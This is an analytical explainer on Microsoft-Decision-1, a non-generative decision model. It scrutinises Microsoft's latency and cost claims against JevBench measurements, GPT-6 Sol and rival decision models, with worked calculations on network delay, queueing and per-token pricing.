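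The size of a model's lead on a general index is a poor guide to how well it will do a particular job. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Saha (2026) tested six decision models, not including Microsoft's, on 100 logs from an AI agent that handles apartment leasing. The models had to find the logs that contained an error, such as a failed booking. OpenAI Decisions was best at separating good logs from bad ones. Liquid AI's d1-ultra has a claimed lead on the Artificial Analysis index, but in this test it was one of three models that could catch at least 80% of the errors with at least 80% of their alarms correct.

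Microsoft's first place therefore has little outside support. JevBench contradicts it most directly, because Jev and OpenAI Decisions were in both comparisons and finished ahead of Microsoft's model on JevBench, although the benchmark's Capability score may include more than correct answers. Zinner's results favour Microsoft's model over Jev on one narrow skill. None of these testers reran Microsoft's 36 benchmarks, so the 83.5% average remains untested. Even if a rerun confirmed it, Microsoft's comparison would leave out much of the competition, because none of the seven rivals came from Liquid AI, Cloudflare or Perplexity.

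## How was the speed measured, and how far ahead of the runner-up is it?

Microsoft reports a median latency of 85 milliseconds for Microsoft-Decision-1. It sent the requests from the same Foundry region, or part of Microsoft's cloud, where the model was running, so they had only a short way to travel. According to the caption of Microsoft's latency chart, which 鲍 reproduces, the figure is the median time for a single request across JevBench's test questions.

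For its rivals, Microsoft used median times from JevBench, adjusted by JevBench's own formula, instead of timing them in the same way as its own model. It checked these figures on 7 October, two days before the release. Microsoft first put its lead over the runner-up at 4.5 times, then at 2.5 times. Both figures compare a time measured inside Microsoft's cloud with an estimate made for a different purpose. JevBench's own timing of Microsoft's model, on 10 October, gave a median of 459 milliseconds.

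### How JevBench times a model

JevBench times hosted models, which run on their providers' servers, differently from self-hosted models, which the tester runs. For a hosted model, Benchmark Heaven sends one request at a time from a server in Germany and records how long the answer takes. That time includes internet travel, any wait at the provider's end and the model's computation. On 20 September, Jev's median time was 650 milliseconds. Its 95th percentile was 720 milliseconds, meaning 95% of requests took less time than that.

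Distance can account for much of such a time. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a hosted model runs in Virginia, about 6,500 kilometres from Frankfurt, a signal needs at least 65 milliseconds to get there and back. A program that opens a new connection for each request must also exchange a few messages with the server before sending the question, and each exchange adds another round trip.

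A model on the tester's own hardware has none of these delays and no other customers to serve. To make its time comparable with that of a hosted model, Benchmark Heaven doubles it, and adds 150 milliseconds if the model ran on Benchmark Heaven's own servers:

adjusted latency = 2 × local latency + 150 milliseconds

Benchmark Heaven also doubles the times for public demos of a model. It says the adjustment is meant to approximate production load and calls it "an assumption, not a measurement". It publishes the raw times next to the adjusted ones.

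### From 4.5 times to 2.5 times

Jaloza's 9 October version of the launch post names Quyet-1.0-Large as the runner-up and lists Microsoft's model as 4.5 times as fast. Since Microsoft's model takes 85 milliseconds, this implies about 380 milliseconds for Quyet. Quyet belongs to a Hugging Face account named chinhnc rather than to a well-known company.

Four days later, on 13 October, the runner-up was a different model. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) reports that Microsoft's model ran 2.5 times faster than H2O.ai's H2O-Lightning-4B, which matches H2O's adjusted latency of 210 milliseconds (210 ÷ 85 ≈ 2.5).

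Microsoft therefore seems to have changed the claim between the evening of 9 October, when it last modified the earlier version, and the morning of 13 October. The time for Microsoft's model probably stayed the same, because both versions put its lead over GPT-6 Sol at about 35 times. At 210 milliseconds, H2O's model would have been faster than Quyet in the first version too, so Microsoft must have left it out of that latency comparison or used a slower figure for it.

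Microsoft's reason for the change is unclear. The PyTorchKR post on the release links Microsoft's editor's note to the addition of Jev, not to the latency comparison. Microsoft may have added the faster runner-up in the same revision. The new claim is less flattering to Microsoft than the 4.5 times figure, which Microsoft has since replaced.

### H2O.ai's objection

H2O.ai objected that the smaller margin was misleading too. Its model takes 29 milliseconds when measured locally, and JevBench's formula turns that into

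2 × 29 + 150 = 208 milliseconds

or roughly the 210 in Microsoft's comparison. Only 29 of the 208 milliseconds, about 14%, come from timing the model. The other 86% come from the adjustment.

A local time of about 30 milliseconds is not unusual for a small decision model. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) describes another, which takes 30.9 milliseconds per decision on a single consumer graphics card. JevBench's formula would give it about 212 milliseconds, almost the same as for H2O's model.

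The size of the models also makes H2O's figure believable. In a single pass, a model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for every token it reads. A JevBench decision has about 950 input tokens on average, so the work is approximately

- 2 × 9 billion × 950 ≈ 17 trillion operations for a model with nine billion weights, like Microsoft's
- 2 × 4 billion × 950 ≈ 8 trillion operations for one with four billion, like H2O's

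On a chip that sustains 500 trillion operations a second, these would take about 34 and 15 milliseconds. Both published times are longer, as expected, because the software around the model adds time. On the same hardware, H2O's model should be faster unless Microsoft's software is much more efficient.

The 85-millisecond figure depends on the inputs being short. Microsoft-Decision-1 accepts up to 32,768 tokens, about 34 times the JevBench average. By the same estimate, the computation alone for an input of that length would take more than a second on this imaginary chip.

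### Is the adjustment fair?

The main argument for an adjustment is that a model with a machine to itself has an easy life. In production, requests arrive at irregular times and sometimes have to wait for one another. If they arrive at random and the model handles them one by one, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait:

average wait = time per request × u ÷ (2 × (1 − u))

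Here u is the share of the time that the model is busy. With H2O's 29 milliseconds per request, the results are these:

| Share of time busy | Requests per second | Average latency, including the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 17 | 44 ms |
| 67% | about 23 | 58 ms |
| 90% | about 31 | 160 ms |

Doubling the local time is therefore about right for a server that is busy two thirds of the time. It is too harsh for a quiet server and too lenient for a crowded one. (Real services complicate this by processing several requests together and by adding machines when traffic grows.)

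There is also a reason to add time for the network. Without it, JevBench would compare Jev's time over the internet with the time of a model on the tester's own server, and nearly every self-hosted model would look faster than it would to a distant customer. Benchmark Heaven had to choose some number, and 150 milliseconds is plausible for a service a few thousand kilometres away.

But adding a fixed amount increases the fastest models' times by the largest percentage. If Quyet's 380 milliseconds came from the same formula, its local time was about 115 milliseconds, four times H2O's. After the adjustment, it is 1.8 times H2O's. The formula hides most of the relative difference between two models that a developer might well want to run on their own machines, where requests don't travel over the internet.

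Microsoft's comparison of the adjusted times with its own is a bigger problem. Benchmark Heaven designed the adjustment for a comparison with hosted models that it timed from Germany. Microsoft timed its model from the same cloud region, so requests did not travel far, and presumably did so before the release, when few if any outside customers were competing for the servers. The 210 milliseconds therefore include an allowance for delays that are mostly absent from the 85 milliseconds.

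No model that Benchmark Heaven ran on its own servers could have won this comparison. Even one that answered instantly would get an adjusted latency of 150 milliseconds, and Microsoft's model would still appear 1.8 times faster.

Comparing H2O's raw 29 milliseconds with Microsoft's 85 would be unfair in the other direction. H2O's model would look 2.9 times faster, but its time was measured locally and includes no network trip. Microsoft's time includes the work of a hosted service, which has to receive the request, check that the customer may use the model, pass the request to a machine and send back the answer. If H2O's model ran as a service in the same region, it would be faster than Microsoft's only if hosting added less than 56 milliseconds, the difference between the two times.

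Applying JevBench's formula to both wouldn't help either. Microsoft's 85 milliseconds would become 2 × 85 + 150 = 320, and H2O's model would appear about 1.5 times faster, but the calculation would count some service delays twice because Microsoft's measurement already includes them.

A fairly simple direct test would be to host H2O's model as a web service in a Foundry region and send the same questions to both models from a third machine in that region. Anyone with suitable hardware can run H2O's model, because its weights are public. Outsiders can only time Microsoft's model as a service, so they can't measure how much of the 85 milliseconds the model itself takes.

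### 459 milliseconds from Germany

JevBench timed Microsoft-Decision-1 over 124 requests on 10 October. The median was 459 milliseconds, 5.4 times Microsoft's own figure. Both figures can be correct because the measurements started and ended at different points.

Distance probably explains only part of the extra 374 milliseconds. Even if the model ran in Virginia and each request needed three round trips, the minimum travel time would be about 195 milliseconds, or roughly half the gap. Real routes are longer than the straight line, and requests may have queued at Microsoft's end the day after the launch.

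All 124 requests came from one country at one time, which is a bigger limitation than their small number. A program running in another part of the world, or on a quieter day, could get a quite different median. With 124 requests, the true median very likely lies between the 41st and 59th percentiles of the measured times, a range of a few dozen milliseconds at most if those times were as tightly bunched as Jev's in September.

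Here are the main figures together, from shortest to longest:

| Model | Median latency | How the tester obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| H2O-Lightning-4B | 29 ms | Local run, with no network trip |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 85 ms | Microsoft's test from the same Foundry region |
| H2O-Lightning-4B | about 210 ms | The local time after JevBench's adjustment |
| Quyet-1.0-Large | about 380 ms | Adjusted time implied by Microsoft's "4.5 times" |
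| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 459 ms | JevBench's test from Germany, 10 October |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 650 ms | JevBench's test from Germany, 20 September |

The last two rows of this table come closest to a fair comparison. Benchmark Heaven timed both models over the internet and found Microsoft's about 1.4 times faster than Jev. The runs were three weeks apart, so changes in traffic or in TypeSafe AI's servers could account for some of the difference. Dividing Jev's 650 milliseconds by Microsoft's 85 would instead give a lead of 7.6 times for the same two models.

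On JevBench's own scale, Microsoft's model would trail both of the models it named as runners-up. Its latency of 459 milliseconds is 2.2 times H2O's adjusted figure and also longer than the 380 milliseconds implied for Quyet. This ranking relies on the assumed doubling and the assumed 150 milliseconds, so it doesn't prove that the other two are faster. But Microsoft accepted those assumptions when it used the adjusted figures for its rivals, and its lead disappears once its own model is timed from Germany too.

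Some generative models also do well on this measure. In JevBench's speed scores of 20 September, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 82, just below Jev's 83. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 78 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 72. A long-distance internet connection adds about the same delay to every model in the same place, which shrinks the relative differences between them.

When an agent makes decisions one after another, where the calling program runs can matter as much as which model it calls. Twenty decisions take 1.7 seconds at 85 milliseconds each, but about 9 seconds at 459 milliseconds each. A developer using Microsoft's model can get closer to 1.7 seconds by running the agent in the same cloud region as the model. If H2O's model ran on the agent's own machine with no queue, the twenty decisions would take about 0.6 seconds.

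### The same model can be fast or slow

Jev's timings vary as widely as those of Microsoft's model. *Learning to Formalize* (2026) cites a test by Rafe and Das in which hosted Jev had a median latency of 138 milliseconds. JevBench's figure was 650 milliseconds. This 4.7-fold difference is larger than either lead Microsoft claimed over a runner-up. The test used Jev as an automated gate, a check that a program runs before it proceeds, so the inputs, as well as the network, may have differed from JevBench's.

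Similarly, in JevBench's September results, the service classifier.dev got a speed score of 88, while Jev got 83 through TypeSafe AI's interface. Classifier.dev runs Jev behind its fast tier, according to its own benchmark page. If the underlying model is the same, the difference must come from how the two companies deliver it, for example where their servers are or whether they reuse stored answers.

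Hardware can have an even larger effect. *Lev-3B* (2026) introduces a small decision model for computer logs and compares it with several hosted models. Lev-3B took 924 milliseconds on an A10G, a modest Nvidia data-centre chip. It took about 172 milliseconds on Nvidia's much more powerful H100, which is 5.4 times faster, with the same model and serving software. The paper attributes the hosted systems' speed advantage to their serving infrastructure rather than their models.

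That comparison also included Microsoft-Decision-1. On the H100, Lev-3B spotted anomalies in logs faster than Microsoft's model and OpenAI Decisions, and came within about 30 milliseconds of Jev. Microsoft's model must therefore have taken more than about 172 milliseconds, at least twice its official median. Only the hosted times included the network trip, although the paper describes its setup as favoring the hosted systems overall.

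Jev apparently beat Microsoft's model in this test, the reverse of the order on JevBench, possibly because the testers sent their requests from different places. A caller near TypeSafe AI's servers would tend to get faster answers from Jev, and one near a Foundry region from Microsoft's model. The two results don't show which model is faster for a typical customer.

Researchers who compare local and hosted models often warn against ranking the models themselves by speed. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026) ran its open models on the same machine as the benchmark, and cautions that their differences from hosted models "do not isolate architecture speed". In *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026), the local model ran on an Apple computer with 8 GB of memory, while Jev and OpenAI's model ran remotely. The paper presents its latencies as observations of those setups. It also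 excludes a warm-up request for each worker process, and records the time of a successful Jev request separately from the full query time, which includes looking up stored answers. These choices can change the median even when the model, hardware and network stay the same.

### Is Microsoft-Decision-1.1 twice as fast?

Microsoft says Microsoft-Decision-1.1 is more than twice as fast as the original, but doesn't give a time in milliseconds with that claim. If the claim refers to the same measurement as the original's median of 85 milliseconds, the new median is below about 43 milliseconds. It is unclear whether Microsoft compared medians, where the requests came from or how long they were.

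A gain of this size is plausible. The successor's underlying model, Gemma 4 26B A4, has 26 billion weights but uses only about four billion of them (the "A4" in its name) for each token, while the original model uses all nine billion of its weights. By the rough rule above, the new model does less than half the arithmetic (4 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.44), though it has to keep many more weights in memory. Microsoft also wrote a custom inference engine, the software that runs the model, which could have increased the speed further.

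Customers far from the servers would notice the improvement much less. Suppose the original model's 85 milliseconds were all computation, and the other 374 milliseconds in JevBench's test came from the network and other delays that the new version leaves unchanged. Halving the computation would then reduce the total by only 9%, from 459 milliseconds to about 417. To get a median below 230 milliseconds from Germany, Microsoft would have to shorten the other delays too.

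## Why is it about 35 times faster than GPT-6 Sol?

Microsoft-Decision-1 is faster mainly because it doesn't generate text, while GPT-6 Sol has to write its answer one token at a time, often after hidden reasoning. Microsoft's figure of 35 is the ratio of the two models' median latencies on JevBench's questions. Microsoft-Decision-1's median is 85 milliseconds, so GPT-6 Sol's would be about 3 seconds (35 × 85 = 2,975 milliseconds).

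It is unclear who timed GPT-6 Sol, or from where. Benchmark Heaven can't have timed it for its 20 September results, because OpenAI released the model about two days later. Microsoft used JevBench's times for rival decision models, so it may well have taken GPT-6 Sol's time from a later JevBench run. In that case, the 3 seconds include the request's trip from a server in Germany, while Microsoft timed its own model from inside its cloud.

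The reasoning setting is also unclear, and it could matter even more. Developers can choose how much effort GPT-6 models put into a request, and at higher settings the models write more hidden reasoning before they answer. Artificial Analysis' *Microsoft Azure* lists how long models on Microsoft's cloud take to produce the first token of an answer:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Time to first answer token |
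|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | None | 1.37 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | Low | 3.22 s |
| GPT-6 Sol | Maximum | 39.33 s |
| GPT-6 Luna | Maximum | 76.09 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 208.93 s |

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model in this table, took 65 times longer at maximum effort than at low effort. That is a bigger difference than the one Microsoft advertised between Microsoft-Decision-1 and GPT-6 Sol, which was about 35 times.

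GPT-6 Sol's implied 3 seconds therefore probably come from a low effort setting. Artificial Analysis includes agentic tasks in its averages, which may require more reasoning than a JevBench question, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 39 seconds and 3. Benchmark Heaven also used low effort when it tested GPT-5.6 Luna in September. If Microsoft had divided the 39 seconds by its own model's 85 milliseconds, it could have claimed to be about 460 times faster.

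OpenAI had already replaced GPT-6 Sol when Microsoft made the comparison. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol was out by 29 September and writes roughly 10–30% more output tokens at the same effort levels. Microsoft's speed lead over it would be slightly larger, unless OpenAI also runs it faster.

### Reading is quick and writing is slow

The latency of a request has three parts:

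latency = network and queue time + reading time + tokens written × time per token

A model reads all the input tokens in one run but needs another run for every token it writes. For each run, the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory.

For a model with nine billion weights, stored in two bytes each, a chip must fetch 18 billion bytes for every token the model writes. At 3 trillion bytes a second, each token takes at least 6 milliseconds. If the chip performs 500 trillion operations a second, the model can read a whole JevBench question in about 34 milliseconds, during which it could write fewer than six tokens.

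Hidden reasoning makes the delay much longer. A generative model may write hundreds of tokens of reasoning before a one-word answer such as "billing", and the developer's program has to wait for all of them.

A decision model writes no tokens, so the last part of the formula is zero. A smaller model also has a shorter reading time. GPT-6 Sol is presumably much larger than Microsoft's nine-billion-weight starting model, although OpenAI can reduce its reading time by spreading the work over many chips.

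Here is one way the two latencies could break down for a caller in Germany. The total for Microsoft's model is JevBench's measurement of 459 milliseconds, rounded, and the total for GPT-6 Sol is the one Microsoft's multiple implies. The breakdown itself is invented, and it assumes that GPT-6 Sol writes 100 tokens a second:

| | GPT-6 Sol | Microsoft-Decision-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Network and queue | 375 ms | 375 ms |
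| Reading | 100 ms | 85 ms |
| Writing | 250 tokens × 10 ms = 2,500 ms | 0 ms |
| Total | 2,975 ms | 460 ms |

The time GPT-6 Sol spends generating tokens accounts for nearly the whole difference. If it skipped the reasoning and wrote only a 15-token answer, its total time would fall to 625 milliseconds, or 1.4 times that of Microsoft's model. That estimate is probably too low, since even the smaller GPT-6 Luna took 1.37 seconds on Azure with reasoning turned off.

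### OpenAI sped up an existing model

OpenAI's Decisions API is good evidence that most of the speed comes from how a model is run. The API, which lets programs get decisions from GPT-6 Luna, entered public testing on 6 October, three days before Microsoft's release. 凤凰网's *OpenAI给GPT-6装上“快脑”！100毫秒做决策，API全面开放* (2026) reports that, according to Nikunj Handa, who leads OpenAI's API products, some tasks that had taken 1 to 3 seconds now took 100 to 180 milliseconds. OpenAI achieved this mainly by changing how it ran the existing Luna model, and Handa mentioned special training only as a possible later step.

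OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) reports a speedup of up to ten times over Luna on the company's ordinary text-generation interface. Customers may see a smaller gain. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) says that the file-storage company Box reported choosing routes about five times faster, with the same accuracy, in a test on 30 insurance certificates.

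If running a model this way makes it ten times faster, another factor of 3.5 is needed to reach Microsoft's figure of 35. The smaller model and the short network trip could both contribute to that remaining factor. This breakdown is rough, because ten is OpenAI's best case and applies to Luna rather than Sol.

OpenAI also added prompt caching, which shortens reading time by saving a model from processing the same context again with every request. It added capacity in several parts of Asia, which should reduce network and queue time for customers there.

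For a developer choosing a decision model, OpenAI's service is a more useful comparison than GPT-6 Sol. The times Handa gives for it, 100 to 180 milliseconds, are only 1.2 to 2.1 times Microsoft's 85 milliseconds, though the two companies may have measured them differently. Microsoft included GPT-6 Luna Decisions in its accuracy comparison but used GPT-6 Sol for its most prominent speed claim.

### Distance shrinks the multiple

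Network delay hardly matters to a model that takes 3 seconds, but it can multiply the latency of one that takes 85 milliseconds.

Suppose that calling from Germany adds the same 374 milliseconds to GPT-6 Sol's latency as to that of Microsoft's model. The multiple then depends on where the caller is and on whether GPT-6 Sol's 2,975 milliseconds already include the delay:

| | Microsoft-Decision-1 | GPT-6 Sol | Multiple |
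|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's claim | 85 ms | 2,975 ms | 35 |
| Caller near both models, delay included in the 2,975 ms | 85 ms | 2,601 ms | 31 |
| Caller in Germany, delay included in the 2,975 ms | 459 ms | 2,975 ms | 6.5 |
| Caller in Germany, delay not included in the 2,975 ms | 459 ms | 3,349 ms | 7.3 |

These figures are illustrations, since nobody has published a matched test of the two models from both places. For the caller in Germany, Microsoft-Decision-1 is about seven times faster than GPT-6 Sol either way. A speedup in the thirties is realistic only for a program that runs close to Microsoft's servers.

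The time saved per decision varies much less between measurements than the speed ratio does. It is about 2.9 seconds by Microsoft's figures and at least 2.5 seconds when measured from Germany. A person waiting for an answer would notice either saving.

Microsoft says the successor, Microsoft-Decision-1.1, is more than twice as fast as the original, which would make it over 70 times faster than GPT-6 Sol if the claim refers to the same measurement. For the caller in Germany, halving the 85 milliseconds would shorten the total wait only slightly, raising the multiple from 6.5 to about 7.1.

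### Twenty decisions in a row

Microsoft's example of 20 consecutive decisions added only 100 milliseconds to each. The difference between GPT-6 Sol and Microsoft's model is much larger. If every decision takes the median time, the totals are:

| | 20 decisions |
|---|---|
| Microsoft-Decision-1, called from the same cloud region | 1.7 s |
| Microsoft-Decision-1, called from Germany | 9.2 s |
| GPT-6 Sol, at the implied 2,975 ms | 59.5 s |

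An agent that made all 20 decisions with GPT-6 Sol would spend about a minute on them. Using Microsoft's model would save 50 to 58 seconds, which could keep a customer from giving up before the result arrives.

But most agents do other work between decisions. If each of the 20 decisions leads to a 10-second step, such as searching a database and writing a summary, the whole job takes about 260 seconds with GPT-6 Sol making the decisions and 202 seconds with Microsoft's model. The job is then only 1.3 times faster, even though the decisions are 35 times faster.

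The gain can be negligible when a job involves fewer decisions. If a five-minute job contains a single decision, switching models saves about 1% of the time. If a support ticket waits two hours for a person to reply, routing it in 85 milliseconds won't get the customer an answer noticeably sooner.

Running decisions in parallel also reduces the time saved. An agent has to make decisions one after another only when each depends on the last. If all 20 are independent, a developer can send them to GPT-6 Sol at once and get all the answers in roughly 3 seconds, or somewhat more, because the program must wait for the slowest. Microsoft's model would still be much faster, but it would save about 3 seconds rather than a minute.

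Like a decision model, a generative model can answer several independent questions about the same text in one request. Artificial Analysis illustrates this with three questions about one complaint. OpenAI's Decisions API accepts up to 400 questions per request.

Putting 20 questions in one request to GPT-6 Sol would add only the time to write the extra answers. At 15 tokens per answer and 100 tokens a second, the 19 additional answers take 2.85 seconds, for a total of about 6 seconds instead of 60. This estimate assumes the model doesn't reason for longer when given more questions, though it might.

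Latency matters even less for large jobs that nobody is waiting for. A company that sorts a million old emails overnight can send hundreds of requests at once, so it will care more about the price and how many requests the provider allows per minute.

### What GPT-6 Sol does with the extra time

GPT-6 Sol can work through a hard question before answering, explain its choice and answer questions that have no fixed list of options. It could decide that the double charge belongs to billing and then write the reply to the customer, whereas Microsoft's model can only do the first step. In its November post on Microsoft-Decision-1.1, Microsoft leaves reasoning, explanation and content creation to generative models.

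GPT-6 Sol might also make better decisions by taking 3 seconds. Microsoft left it out of the 36-benchmark accuracy comparison, so those results don't show how many more questions it would get right with that time. It may get no more right on easy tickets, but a model that reasons could have a real advantage on a contract clause with three exceptions.

The simplest option for a developer who wants a generative model but finds 3 seconds too slow is to lower the reasoning effort, if it isn't already at its lowest. Another is to choose a smaller model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* recommends GPT-6.1 Sol for complex work and describes GPT-6.1 Terra as "fast and efficient". Artificial Analysis measured 1.37 seconds for GPT-6 Luna on Azure without reasoning, which is 16 times Microsoft's 85 milliseconds but three times JevBench's 459. These multiples are approximate because Artificial Analysis used different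 requests from JevBench and stopped timing at the first token of the answer.

Faster hardware can also shorten the time per token. OpenAI has run GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Sol, at up to 750 output tokens per second on Cerebras chips, in a mode called Ultrafast. If OpenAI offered the same mode for GPT-6 Sol, the 250 tokens in the breakdown above would take a third of a second at that speed instead of 2.5 seconds. The total would fall to about 0.8 seconds, less than twice the latency of Microsoft's model when called from Germany.

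Developers can also use both kinds of model together. Suppose Microsoft's model handles every ticket first, and the program passes the 20% with the least certain scores on to GPT-6 Sol. The average time per ticket is then

85 + 0.2 × 2,975 = 680 milliseconds

which is 4.4 times faster than sending everything to GPT-6 Sol. The median would still be about 85 milliseconds, because four in five tickets never reach the slower model, but one customer in five would wait more than 3 seconds.

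## What does a decision cost when output is free?

A thousand typical decisions from Microsoft-Decision-1 cost about four cents. Microsoft charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, and an average JevBench decision has about 950 input tokens:

950 × $0.042 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0000399

The model accepts at most 32,768 tokens, so even the longest request costs only about a seventh of a cent.

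These amounts are approximate, because models split the same text into tokens differently. Benchmark Heaven lists djev, a decision model that Maisa built on a version of Google's Gemma, at $0.026 per thousand decisions. At djev's announced price of $0.035 per million tokens, that implies about 740 tokens per decision instead of 950. Microsoft also built Microsoft-Decision-1.1 on a Gemma model, whereas the original started from Qwen, so customers who upgrade may pay a different amount for the same ticket even though the price per token is the same.

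### Regional prices

When Nopanen deployed the model at launch, Foundry offered two deployment types. Global Standard lets Microsoft process a request in any supported Azure region, while Data Zone Standard keeps processing within an area such as the EU. Nopanen chose Global Standard for testing because it is usually cheaper, but warned against using it for customer data.

Microsoft's price list for Microsoft-Decision-1.1 shows how much the restriction costs. Output is free in every case:

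| Deployment type | Input price per million tokens | Premium over global | A million 950-token decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Standard | $0.042 | none | $39.90 |
| US Data Zone | $0.046 | 10% | $43.70 |
| EU Data Zone | $0.050 | 19% | $47.50 |
| APAC Data Zone | $0.050 | 19% | $47.50 |

The same 10% premium applies to GPT-6 Astra, which StorageReview's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra launches in Microsoft Foundry with agentic execution* lists at $10 per million input tokens globally and $11 in the US Data Zone. Decisions are so cheap that a European company would pay only $7.60 extra per million to keep the processing in the EU.

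### Free output is worth about 1%

Microsoft loses very little revenue by not charging for output. When Kim and Qardahji used the model to judge other AI systems' answers, it returned about two output tokens per call, while generative models doing the same job returned 170 to 440.

Providers usually charge several times as much for output as for input, because writing is so much slower than reading. Suppose Microsoft charged six times as much. Two output tokens would then cost the same as 12 input tokens, which would add

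12 ÷ 950 ≈ 1.3%

to the price of a decision. Microsoft could collect the same money by raising its input price from $0.042 to $0.0425.

Those two tokens take even less computing than this suggests, since the scores are ready once the model has read the input. *What Is Jev?* (Karo, 2026) reports that TypeSafe AI's founder gave the same reason for Jev's free output: "Output tokens are free because they're too cheap to meter."

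Free output saves somewhat more money when one request contains many questions. Microsoft's *Announcing Decision APIs as actions in Azure Logic Apps* (2026) gives the output as one token per answer. A request with 50 questions of 40 tokens each about a 950-token document therefore has 2,950 input tokens and 50 output tokens. If each output token were priced at six times an input token, output would add about 10% to the input cost.

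### What makes the bill larger

Microsoft charges only for input, so the bill depends on how much text the developer sends. A customer's message is often the smallest part of that text. Each request also contains the question, a description of each option and any rules the model should apply, and Microsoft charges for all of them.

Consider a help desk that sorts tickets into 60 categories and describes each in 25 tokens. The descriptions take up 1,500 tokens, while the ticket and the question may take only 100. Here is how that compares with other inputs:

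| Input | Tokens | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Short ticket, three teams | 100 | $0.004 |
| Average JevBench decision | 950 | $0.040 |
| Short ticket, 60 categories | 1,600 | $0.067 |
| A 2,000-word article with four questions | 2,994 | $0.126 |
| Longest input the model accepts | 32,768 | $1.38 |

The help desk could shorten its requests by choosing among six groups first and then among the ten categories in the winning group. It would send each ticket twice but only 16 descriptions, using 600 tokens instead of 1,600. This would save $42 per million tickets. At these prices, the saving is rarely worth a second delay on every ticket and the risk of choosing the wrong group first, which would make the right category unreachable.

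Grading another AI system's work takes longer inputs, because the model has to read both the work and the criteria. Kim and Qardahji estimate that this use costs $0.12 per thousand calls. At the global price, that implies about 2,900 tokens per call, three times the JevBench average.

### Several questions can share one input

The easiest way to waste money is to resend the same document with every question. A developer can avoid this by putting all the questions about it in one request.

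The article in the table comes from Karo's use of Jev. Karo asked four questions about a 2,000-word draft and paid $0.000126. If about 2,700 of the 2,994 tokens were the draft itself, four separate requests would have used

4 × 2,700 + 294 = 11,094 tokens

and cost 3.7 times as much. The total of 2,994 also shows that TypeSafe AI counted the draft once, not four times. Microsoft presumably counts in the same way, since it presents shared input as a means of saving tokens. A developer can check, because the response reports token usage, according to the PyTorchKR post on the release.

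Sharing doesn't help when each decision depends on the result of the last one. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each adding 500 tokens to its history, and the developer sends the whole history with every decision. The requests grow from 500 tokens to 10,000, and all 20 total 105,000. If the latest step is enough for each decision, sending only that step cuts the total to 10,000 tokens. The cost per job falls from $0.0044 to $0.0004, a saving that becomes noticeable only after many thousands of jobs.

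### Microsoft's cost chart and GPT-6 Sol

Microsoft's launch post included a chart comparing the cost of classifying the same text with different models. According to the caption in 鲍's article, which reproduces the chart, GPT-6 Sol costs tens of times as much as Microsoft-Decision-1.

The input prices alone are enough to explain that. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, gives GPT-6 Sol's list price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Its input price is 48 times Microsoft's (2 ÷ 0.042). Output raises the multiple further:

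multiple ≈ 48 + 238 × (output tokens ÷ input tokens)

The 238 is GPT-6 Sol's output price divided by Microsoft's input price. For a 950-token decision, the results are these:

| GPT-6 Sol's output | GPT-6 Sol, per 1,000 decisions | Multiple of Microsoft's $0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens (a short answer) | $2.05 | 51 |
| 250 tokens (with some reasoning) | $4.40 | 110 |
| 1,000 tokens (with more reasoning) | $11.90 | 298 |

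GPT-6 Sol's hidden reasoning counts as output, so the effort setting affects both cost and speed. "Tens of times" implies a multiple below 100, so if the chart used inputs of about 950 tokens and list prices, GPT-6 Sol must have written fewer than about 210 tokens per decision. That fits a low effort setting, which is also the most likely explanation for its implied 3-second latency.

The cost ratio is higher for shorter texts because the answer is longer relative to the input. With a 100-token comment and 60 tokens of output, GPT-6 Sol would cost about 190 times as much as Microsoft's model. This may be why Microsoft reports a roughly 200-fold saving for short game feedback at Xbox.

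Unlike a decision model, GPT-6 Sol also needs instructions on how to format its answer. A hundred tokens of instructions would add $0.20 per thousand decisions, five times the entire cost of the same decisions on Microsoft's model.

Most of the gap in Microsoft's chart comes from the choice of GPT-6 Sol, but developers can use cheaper generative models. GPT-6 Luna costs one twentieth as much per token as Sol, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. With 950 input tokens and a 15-token answer per decision, a thousand decisions cost $0.10, only 2.6 times Microsoft's price. With 250 tokens of output, they cost $0.22, or 5.5 times Microsoft's price.

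### A month of support tickets

A help desk that receives a million tickets a month, with 950 input tokens each, would pay Microsoft about $40 to route them all. In practice it would pass doubtful tickets on to a more capable model or to a person. If GPT-6 Sol reads the same 950 tokens and writes 250, each of those tickets costs another $0.0044:

| Share passed on to GPT-6 Sol | Microsoft-Decision-1 | GPT-6 Sol | Total |
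|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 | $0 | $40 |
| 1% | $40 | $44 | $84 |
| 5% | $40 | $220 | $260 |
| 20% | $40 | $880 | $920 |
| All tickets, without Microsoft's model | $0 | $4,400 | $4,400 |

GPT-6 Sol becomes the larger expense once the help desk passes more than about 0.9% of its tickets to it. At 20%, it makes up 96% of the bill. Halving Microsoft's price would then save the help desk $20, while passing on 15% of the tickets instead of 20% would save $220. Good calibration is therefore worth more than a lower price, because it lets the help desk trust more of Microsoft-Decision-1's answers.

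The second model may also do much more than choose a team. In a demonstration with an imaginary bank and synthetic data, Microsoft (2026) ran an AI agent that investigates card fraud and drafts a recommendation. The agent cost about 10 cents per case at first, and about 40 cents after Microsoft switched to a bigger model and reworked the prompt. A million routing decisions cost as much as about 400 cases at the lower price, or about 100 at the higher one.

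People cost more still. If a support worker costs $30 an hour and, as in the earlier example, takes one minute to sort a ticket by hand and ten minutes to fix a misrouted one, sorting a ticket costs $0.50 and a mistake costs $5. That $5 would pay for 125,000 decisions by Microsoft's model. A free rival that made eight more mistakes a month would save nothing overall.

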